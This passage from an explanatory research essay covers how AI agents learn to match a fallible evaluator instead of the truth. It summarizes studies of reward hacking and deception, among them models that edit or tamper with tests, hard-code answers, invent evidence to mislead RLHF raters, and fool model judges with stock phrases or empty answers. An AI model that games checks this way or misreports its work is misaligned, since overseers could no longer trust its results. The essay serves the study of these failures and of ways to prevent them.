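The designer can mix in functions with known labels instead of paying an engineer to investigate functions after the evaluator has judged them. These golden questions can include both correct and broken code, and the designer can reuse them with other evaluators.

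In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyze how many golden questions a company needs. In their model, the company announces a test and a payment, and an annotator then decides how hard to work. In one version, the annotator answers carefully with probability θ and otherwise guesses. The company can't observe θ, so it estimates θ from n golden questions. Every annotator gets a base salary, and those whose estimated θ passes the test also get a bonus.

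If the annotator's effort were fixed safely above the passing mark, the risk of failing would shrink exponentially as the number of test questions, n, increased. But an annotator who knows the test is accurate can save effort by working just hard enough to pass. As the test gets better, the annotator benefits from working closer to the passing mark, where luck still matters. Liu and colleagues prove that when the company sets the payments to produce the effort it wants, the remaining uncertainty in the test result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Ignoring constants, this is 0.047 for 100 questions and 0.020 for 400, so quadrupling the number of questions reduces it by a little over half. The company's loss compared with controlling effort directly shrinks at the same rate.

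This uncertainty matters because the model assumes that annotators dislike risk, so the company must pay them extra for the chance of unfairly missing the bonus. If an annotator cared only about average pay, one golden question would be enough in theory. The condition for spot checks likewise involves only averages.

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for choosing golden questions. Their answers should be certain, because otherwise a wrong answer may reflect a reasonable difference of opinion. Golden questions should also look like the other questions, so that annotators treat both the same way. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred, because annotators may learn to recognise a small set.

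One study used a reward model, which predicts human preferences, to find suitable questions about which of two AI answers is better. It selected the questions on which the model was most confident. In most of the six datasets, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of questions where it was most confident.

They then tested the selected questions with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. For comparison, they used attention checks that told people which option to choose. They separated annotators who got every golden question right from those who got at least one wrong, and compared the two groups' accuracy on the ordinary questions. The gap was larger with the selected questions than with the attention checks. This suggests that realistic golden questions better identify careful annotators, but it doesn't show how much the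 prospect of a bonus made people work harder.

The two criteria can also conflict. The questions with the most certain answers tend to be the easiest, and an evaluator can get all of them right without looking for subtle errors. In code, a function that crashes on every input has a more certain label than one that fails only in the year 2100. Choosing golden questions by a model's confidence also means that a worker who copies a similar model will probably pass the test. As with sentinel tasks, using real mistakes that were discovered later would help with both problems.

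## What does an AI learn to say when its evaluator cannot see the truth?

Spot checks and golden questions can lead an evaluator to work carefully and report honestly, but the evaluator can still be wrong. The agent's reward depends on the evaluator's conclusion, so if the agent can tell in advance that the evaluator will be wrong, it gets a higher reward by saying something false.

Suppose an agent has to say whether a function is correct or faulty. As in Friedl and colleagues' diagram, it earns a point only if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. They use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities in the agent's internal model of the world, and don't claim that it has a mind.

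### Matching the truth and matching the evaluator

If the evaluator can see the label, its best guess is the label. An agent that is 90% sure the function is faulty then expects 0.9 points for answering "faulty" and 0.1 for answering "correct", so the agent does best by giving its honest best guess, even though that guess will sometimes be wrong.

Now suppose the evaluator cannot observe the correct label. The agent is still 90% sure that the function is faulty, because the code seems to treat 2100 as a leap year. Reviewers miss this kind of fault 80% of the time, but they never reject good code. They will approve the function if it is faulty and they miss the fault (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if it is correct (0.10). So the agent expects 0.82 points for "correct" and 0.18 for "faulty".

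Suppose reviewers instead give the wrong verdict on a random 20% of functions, whether good or bad. They reject the function with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the agent still does best by answering "faulty".

| Evaluator | Reward for "faulty" | Reward for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the label | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Errs at random 20% of the time | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Misses 80% of faults of this kind, never rejects good code | 0.18 | 0.82 |

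Random errors reduce the advantage of honesty but do not eliminate it, as long as the evaluator errs less than half the time. If the evaluator errs with probability e regardless of the code, the gap between the two rewards is 1 − 2e times as large as it would be with the true label. Here it falls from 0.80 to 0.48.

The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether reviewers reward lying. If 2% of all functions have a leap-year fault, reviewers who miss 80% of these faults and make no other mistakes are wrong about only 1.6% of functions. They are far more accurate than reviewers who err at random 20% of the time, but they reward the agent for lying about leap years and the random reviewers do not.

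Reviewers who miss fewer faults can still give an agent a reason to misreport if it is less certain. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of faults and never reject good code. An agent that is 60% sure a function is faulty expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 points for saying so and 0.52 for calling it correct. Reporting the fault has the higher expected score only if the agent is more than 62.5% sure.

Asking the agent for a probability doesn't remove the problem, because a Brier reward based on the reviewers' verdict leads the agent to state the probability of that verdict. Suppose the agent gives the function a 10% chance of being correct. If reviewers miss 80% of leap-year faults, the agent would state a 0.82 probability of approval. If reviewers instead made random errors 20% of the time, the agent would state 0.26, and a designer who knew the error rate could recover the agent's belief: (0.26 − 0.2)/0.6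 = 0.10. A designer who knew the miss rate for leap-year faults could make a similar correction, but it would be simpler to tell the reviewers about leap years.

### Experiments with random and predictable mistakes

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by training two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked the models' answers against the correct ones, and the researchers added various kinds of mistakes to its verdicts. They call a mistake random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the model wrote.

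Moderate random errors slowed the models' learning but hardly changed their final performance. Systematic false alarms had a similar effect. When the program rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and then learned to add. Reviewers who wrongly reject an unusual coding style would likewise probably do little harm, since an agent can change its style and still write correct code.

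Systematic false approvals did more damage. When the program accepted answers that were close enough to the right one, it soon approved almost every answer, and the models stopped improving. In other runs, it accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the larger model began its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

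*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the "python" rule reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%, while the "Certainly" rule left it at 64.3%. A model has to come across a loophole before it can learn to use it. The damage in these experiments depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained by doing so. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

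Models can sometimes learn well despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 76% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the rates of false approvals and false alarms separately in code training. The model's average unit-test reward peaked at 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. At 50%, the verdicts are no better than coin tosses, so most of that score must come from something other than learning which programs are correct, such as the model's existing ability. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for robustness than it first appears,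 and most of its results come from a single random seed.

### When the evaluator's mistakes are learnable

Friedl and colleagues call an agent an evaluation simulator if it answers what the evaluator will believe. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns learnable mistakes, which are cases where, given everything the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The leap-year case is an example, because the most probable verdict is "correct" (0.82) but the function is most probably faulty (0.90).

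The theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means the agent earns the highest possible expected reward under every set of conditions considered.

The agent earns a point for matching the verdict, so the best answer is always the most probable verdict, and a robustly capable agent gives that answer. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that an agent that performs this well across enough different conditions must have an accurate model of its environment. The agent therefore says that the function is correct, because that is the most probable verdict, even though it believes the function is faulty.

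Such an agent may not lie often, because simulating the evaluator and being honest lead to the same answer whenever the evaluator is right. In our example, the agent might give honest answers for 98% of the functions and dishonest ones only for those with leap-year faults, where its knowledge would be most useful to the company.

The proof assumes that the agent's answer cannot influence anything else that affects its reward. This is reasonable for a one-word answer about someone else's code. The assumption fails if the agent edits the tests or writes an explanation that might persuade the reviewer. Dropping it gives the agent more ways to earn reward without being right, so doing so seems unlikely to make honesty easier.

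Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "Is this function correct?" refers to the same fact for both. If an AI represents programs in a way that has no counterpart to our idea of correctness, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. They leave this case to future work.

### When the evaluator is always right in training

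A designer might respond by using only labels that are certain. For example, a senior engineer could label simple functions, on which she never makes a mistake, and the company could then use the agent to find subtle faults she would miss.

Theorem 5.2 shows that this doesn't guarantee honesty either. Consider two goals the agent could acquire:

- say what is most probably true about the code;
- say what the engineer would conclude about the code.

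On the simple functions, both goals produce the same answers and earn the same reward. The answers differ only on code the engineer would be wrong about, and the training data contains no such code. An agent with the second goal, the simulator, therefore does as well in training as an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes under even one set of conditions outside training, a training method that does not favor one capable agent over another may produce the simulator.

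This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Adding harder functions to the training data leaves fewer situations in which the two goals differ. It rules out misgeneralisation only if the evaluator never errs on anything the agent might encounter.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on what "indifferent" means. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. If it could produce any agent that does perfectly in training, and the simulator does perfectly, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem adds a precise description of the two goals and of how little it takes for them to diverge.

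The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It assigns no probability to either agent, so a method that produced honest agents 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. To learn what usually happens, we have to look at which agent training tends to produce in practice when both earn the same reward.

### The human simulator

The idea behind both theorems comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI has to represent the tampering internally to predict the misleading picture. A person who sees only the picture will think the diamond is safe. They ask whether we can train the AI to report the tampering.

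The obvious approach is to add a part to the network that answers questions, called a "reporter", and train it on cases that people understand well. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator looks up the AI's own conclusion about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

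They noticed that if the people labelling the examples make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes. If the labellers never make a mistake, the two reporters behave identically on the training data. Friedl and colleagues stated these observations formally and proved them, and their evaluation simulator also covers evaluators that aren't human, such as test suites.

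Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works however the AI reasons, so they rejected any proposal if they could describe a plausible case where it fails. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that such a method exists.

### Making training prefer the honest agent

If two reporters answer equally well, training can still prefer one because of how it works inside. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that might favor the direct translator, and found a problem with each:

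| What training penalizes | Why the direct translator might win | How it might still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons | The AI's own model may be so large or so foreign that translating it is even more complex |
| Computation | The translator can reuse inferences that the AI has already made | Simulating a person may be cheap if the training questions require no difficult inference |
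| Use of the AI's later calculations | The AI works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show | If a thief disables the camera first, the AI can tell that nobody will notice before it can tell whether the theft will happen |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator considers each case separately | A false but consistent story may be easy to find |

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable or more sensitive to the AI's internal state. A human simulator ignores anything the person can't see, so its answers should vary less. But it could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video, which would make its answers vary a great deal without making them more honest.

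These thought experiments show only that each penalty could fail. For today's language models, the simplicity argument may be stronger than the table suggests. These models learned about leap years from the same kind of text as we did, so it may be easier for them to judge whether code mishandles the year 2100 than whether a particular reviewer would notice. The argument gets weaker as models represent code in ways that people don't.

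Designers can also reward the agent based on its internal states. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply to such rewards, because it covers only feedback that depends solely on behaviour. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tried this with a detector that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a response is deceptive. They trained the detector on responses already labelled as true or false, about 5% of their data, and used it to help label the rest.

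A true response scored 1 point, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average. This is less than a true response scores if the detector catches more than a third of lies.

How often the model lied also depended on how it was trained. When it learned from a fixed set of responses, it lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy. When it generated its own responses and received a score for each, it sometimes lied more than 85% of the time without being caught. By trying different responses, a model can discover which lies the detector misses and learn to tell those instead of more typical ones.

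The exploring model became honest if the detector was accurate enough, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Cundy and Gleave started from models that already had some training in honesty, so staying close to the starting point helped. They could also check every response against information in the prompt. But for code with faults that nobody can find, there would be no reliable labels for training the detector.

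### Does honesty carry over from easy questions to hard ones?

The best-known evidence in favor comes from weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original result, published by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2023. A GPT-4-level model learned a task only from a GPT-2-level model's labels. It performed much better than its teacher, closing a substantial part of the gap between the two, even though training rewarded it for reproducing the teacher's labels, mistakes included.

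This shows that real training doesn't always produce a simulator. Theorem 5.1 still holds, because the strong model wasn't robustly capable in the required sense. A perfect student would have learned every predictable mistake its teacher made. One proposed explanation is that training stopped before the student had absorbed all of the teacher's errors. Another is that regularization (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions) kept it from absorbing them. If either is right, the student avoided the mistakes because it was not fully optimized, and longer or more effective training could make it imitate its teacher more closely.

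A more hopeful explanation is that the weak labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this explanation, but assumes that the strong model learned the relevant concepts during pre-training. That assumption is plausible for leap years, but less so for a kind of fault that has never appeared in any text.

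The student's accuracy also depends on which of its teachers' mistakes it learns. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes students that learn linearly from a fixed set of features. Such a student filters out errors that it can't express in those features and copies the rest. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other.

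The designer may be unable to tell whether learning from a teacher will increase or reduce error. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, the same teachers and the same trained students. Only the hidden truth differs. Learning from the first teacher raises the squared error by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, but a limited number of true labels can. These results don't apply directly to language models, which learn in more complicated ways, but a blind spot such as leap years is easy to express and therefore easy to copy.

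*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also provides direct evidence that models don't reliably favor truth over what merely sounds true. It gave models examples of obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Both "say what is true" and "say what sounds true" fit the obvious examples, but they give different answers to the test questions. The models switched back and forth between the two during pre-training, so more training didn't steadily make them better at telling truth from plausibility.

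This is close to the situation in Theorem 5.2, with popular opinion as the evaluator. It suggests that when two rules are equally successful, which one a model adopts can depend on when we stop training it.

Some of the more positive results may also be due to easy test datasets. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that in the usual datasets, no feature is more noticeable to the model than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets without these properties and tested standard methods for training on easy questions or without any labels. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. Code review presents all three challenges, because code can look tidy and be wrong,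 most functions are correct, and even the model cannot find some faults.

### Telling the agent how good its evaluator is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluator in each training prompt. After training, they tell the model that its evaluator is strict, hoping it will behave accordingly.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for agreeing with one. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator could be misled. In the main condition, the prompt stated this level. At the end, the researchers tested the model with a stated level of 0%, which it had never seen.

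The model wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the labels. But it learned to respond to the label in only six of the nine runs. In the other three, it stayed about as agreeable as before.

The rewards help explain the improvement. If s was spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model without the labels had no reason to change. A model with the labels could learn from the many training cases with s below 1 that honesty earned more there, and then only had to extend that pattern to s = 0. The researchers could write accurate labels because they knew exactly how misleading each reward was, but a company couldn't do so for a reviewer blind spot it doesn't know about.

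### Labels beyond what the agent knows

Even a correct label can teach dishonesty if the agent disagrees with it, as an experiment in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) suggests. *Spilling the Beans* trains a model to admit, when asked, whether its previous answer was true, in the hope that it will become more honest about other things, such as hidden objectives.

To separate what the model apparently believed from what was true, the researchers chose very hard exam questions that it got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. The improvement in honesty elsewhere mostly disappeared when they trained the model to give admissions that were factually correct but contradicted its beliefs, and much of it returned when the admissions matched its beliefs but were factually wrong.

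This is only one experiment, and repeating the same wrong answer is an imperfect sign of belief, but the result supports the distinction between truthful and honest answers. It also suggests that if a company discovers faults the agent couldn't have recognized and trains it to call the affected functions faulty, the agent may learn to say things it has no reason to believe, even though the labels are accurate. It may be better to train honesty on code the agent understands and to teach it about new kinds of faults separately.

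### Paying for answers and training a habit

Economists have well-tested ways to get people to reveal what they know. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so everyone does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Proper scoring rules and peer prediction also take participants' goals as given and set the payments so that honesty serves those goals.

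Friedl and colleagues explain why this doesn't solve their problem. An auction reveals what the bidders think only because the auctioneer actually hands over the object and charges the price. A deployed AI usually receives nothing for its answers. It keeps responding the way its training rewards taught it to, whether or not anybody is scoring it. The designer needs training to produce a general habit of honesty, but a rule that makes honesty the best policy in training could also produce other habits.

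The model that Damani and colleagues trained with a proper scoring rule showed a mild version of this. It was much less well calibrated on other kinds of questions.

The company could keep scoring the agent after deployment, for instance by using an engineer's spot checks for further training. That would help with faults the engineer can find, including those that ordinary reviewers miss. If she can't find a fault either, the agent would again earn its point by predicting her mistake.

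## How do AI systems exploit tests and judges in practice?

Unit tests, human reviewers and model judges all make predictable mistakes, and researchers have measured how AI systems exploit them.

### Passing tests without solving the task

A test suite for the date function might compare its output with the right answer for thirty pairs of dates. An agent can pass all thirty tests without writing a correct function by storing the answers and returning them for those dates. If it can edit the test files, it can change the expected answers. It can also tamper with the comparison so that any output counts as a match.

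On an ordinary task, these programs are hard to tell from real solutions because both pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem by creating tasks that no program can pass while following the instructions. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. For the date function, an altered test might treat 2100 as a leap year. One version of each task contains a single wrong expected result like this, and the other keeps the original test beside the altered one, so that the two contradict each other. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as cheating.

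On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. The lower figure is better evidence of deliberate cheating, because an agent working in a large codebase might mistake a single altered value for the intended behaviour, but no program can pass two contradictory tests without cheating. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong expected value, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

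The rates depended heavily on the instructions and on what else the agent could do:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

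All four rows are for contradictory tests. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a variety of methods.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average pass rate across all models from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

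### Cheating on ordinary tasks

*ImpossibleBench* tests agents on tasks that honest work cannot solve. Cheating is much rarer on ordinary tasks, where honest work often succeeds. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used an AI tool to search the records of past evaluations for cheating. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works. Whether a solution is cheating thus depends on the evaluator's intent, according to a background page from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. A model can therefore cheat without breaking any stated rule.

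| Evaluation | What the agents did | Share of records with a successful case |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found published answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code or fitted it to the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on vulnerable software) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

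The 0.2% comes entirely from o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 tasks this way. CAISI found no such case for GPT-5 or the three other models it ran on the same tasks. All five models edited test files at least once, but the scoring system restores those files before grading, so the edits had no effect. On Cybench, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. The success rates therefore depend on how well the grader is protected as well as on how the models behave.

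NIST's figures are lower bounds, because its tool can miss cases. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the same warning about its automated monitor. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, where every case of cheating was known, model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. NIST reports that its tool became more reliable when it was given the intended solution, which is available for old benchmark tasks but usually not for new work.

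Other measurements fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark by Thaman in which 13 frontier models exploited the graders of tool-use tasks at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Closing the loopholes reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. They also cite an audit by Rajan in which an automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled. That figure measures how many tasks have tests that can be exploited, but it is only weak evidence of how often an agent would exploit them.

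### Tests that reject correct code

The same benchmarks also reject many correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details that the task didn't specify. For example, one task's tests import a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

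The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. The 59.4% figure is higher because it covers only the 138 tasks audited, which were ones o3 found difficult. Any flawed tasks among the other 362 would raise the 16%.

These false alarms lower everybody's score, and they also tend to favor agents that have seen the solution over agents that solve the problem from scratch. An agent can't work out an unstated function name, but it can remember the name if the real fix was in its training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

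OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Some of these tasks have tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

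Top scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so broken tasks must account for at least 14 percentage points of the best model's score. Tests that check too little could explain about 9 of those points. The rest would have to come from tasks with unstated or misleading requirements. Models may sometimes have guessed those requirements, but they may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

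### People who approve what they cannot check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that approximates people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They hired 35 readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge output from the models before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per question, and programmers had ten minutes per program.

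The reward for the passages came from models trained on people's judgments, either of similar answers or of chatbot responses in general. There were too few human judgments of the programs to train such a model. The students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues gave the model a point for passing the two simplest tests available.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
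|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Training with the task-specific reward barely made the models' answers more correct, but it raised the share of incorrect answers that evaluators approved from 41.0% to 65.1%. False approvals of programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models made up evidence or quoted it selectively, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

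Wen and colleagues also report that evaluators became more confident in their false approvals, but the pay scheme gave evaluators a reason to overstate their confidence. When they judged programs, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. If a verdict has probability p of being right, the evaluator expects 1 + 8p dollars for claiming certainty and 2 + 2p for claiming 75%. Certainty pays more whenever p is above 1/6, so an evaluator who wants to earn the most should always claim certainty. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule and advise caution about the confidence figures. The approvals are more trustworthy than those figures, since evaluators still earned the most by choosing the verdict they considered more likely.

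The study used small models that are now old, and its evaluators worked under tight time limits. The reward for programs was also deliberately made as shallow as the students' own checks. The results therefore show what can happen when the reward misses the same errors as the evaluators, but the effect could be much larger or smaller with current models or reviewers who have more time.

### Choosing between an informed answer and a guess

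Wen and colleagues had people judge one answer at a time. Developers also often ask people to compare two answers, and reward the preferred one. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, analyze this as a game between a judge, an expert who knows the truth and a "quack" who knows nothing. The expert and the quack each care only about whether the judge chooses them.

Suppose a loan function gets the monthly total wrong by an amount between −1 and 1 (in thousands of pounds), with every amount equally likely. One AI has run the function and knows the amount, while another hasn't and can only guess. The judge doesn't know which AI is which, but has an estimate of the amount that is off by at most 0.5 in either direction, with every error equally likely. Any answer more than 0.5 from the estimate must therefore be wrong.

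A guess of 0 passes this check 50% of the time and a guess of 1 only 25%, because the judge's estimate is rarely close to 1. If the judge chose at random between two plausible answers, the uninformed AI would do best by guessing 0. The AI would then be pandering, because it would give the answer the judge is most likely to find plausible, whether or not it is true.

The judge can prevent it by favoring the more extreme answer when both are plausible. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack spreads its guesses evenly over the range. Its guesses then have the same distribution as true answers, so the judge can't tell which of two plausible answers is the expert's and loses nothing by favoring the more extreme one.

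In our example, the uninformed AI is chosen about 21% of the time whatever it guesses. A guess of 0 is plausible half the time, and when it is plausible it wins 42% of the time. A guess of 1 is plausible a quarter of the time, and when it is plausible it wins 83% of the time. The informed AI has no reason to exaggerate, because the true answer never contradicts the judge's estimate and an exaggerated one might.

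Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of questioning the two speakers would identify the expert more often. Some pandering returns under less simple assumptions. For example, if extreme amounts are rarer than moderate ones, the quack may avoid extreme guesses altogether. The expert still tells the truth in every version of the model they study.

This result is encouraging, but it requires a judge whose estimate never rules out the truth. A reviewer who forgets about leap years would find the true answer implausible, and the informed AI would lose by giving it. The analysis also assumes that one speaker knows more than the other, so it is less useful when a developer compares two answers from the same AI. Hörner and Onuchic call its predictions about AI errors testable but present no experiments with AI systems.

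### Model judges and empty answers

Developers also use language models as judges, especially in fields such as medicine and writing where no program can check the answer. Gupta and Joshi find that these judges usually err by approving wrong answers, whereas programs that compare an answer with a key usually err by rejecting correct ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a model judge had a false approval rate of 33.6% and a false alarm rate of 16.2%, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based checker.

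Some AI judges approve answers that have almost no content. In *One token to fool LLM-as-a-judge*, Zhao and colleagues submitted answers that consisted only of a punctuation mark or a stock phrase for opening an explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of these on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When a model was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the same stock phrase.

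Models can discover such weaknesses without help. Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on mathematics problems using a judge that answered yes or no. In 5 of 10 runs the model collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, which it settled on within about 170 training steps.

Judges can also reward style in answers that look normal. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model against a judge that scores each step of the model's reasoning. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain came from the wording.

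A better judge doesn't always solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges score medical answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Of the items newly credited during training with a weak judge, the share that the answer didn't satisfy rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such increase with a strong judge. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Apparently, the strong judge applied the rubric accurately, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

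### When errors weaken the reward and when they redirect it

Gupta and Joshi use a simple formula to show why training can survive a high rate of random errors. Let r₊ be the rate of false approvals among incorrect answers and r₋ the rate of false alarms among correct ones. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Then

expected reward = r₊ + (1 − r₊ − r₋) × true reward.

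If r₊ is 0.2 and r₋ is 0.1, an incorrect answer earns 0.2 points on average and a correct one 0.9. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so training still favors correct answers, but less strongly. Adding 0.2 to every answer's average reward has no effect, because the usual training method compares each answer with the average for several answers to the same question. For the two mathematics checkers above, the difference is 0.50 for the model judge and 0.90 for the rule-based one. If r₊ and r₋ add up to 1, training favors neither correct nor incorrect answers, and if they add up to more than 1, it favors incorrect ones.

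The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the judge instead approves 95% of answers that contain a certain phrase, right or wrong, and keeps its old error rates on all other answers. If 1% of incorrect answers contain the phrase, the overall rate of false approvals is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.21, and an audit would find little unusual. But the agent can earn 0.95 points on average by using the phrase, compared with 0.9 for correct answers without it. As training makes the phrase more common, the rate of false approvals approaches 95% and the difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers disappears.

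Training can reinforce the phrase even if it is rare at first. If the agent writes eight answers to each question and 1% of answers contain the phrase, about 8% of questions will have at least one answer that contains it.

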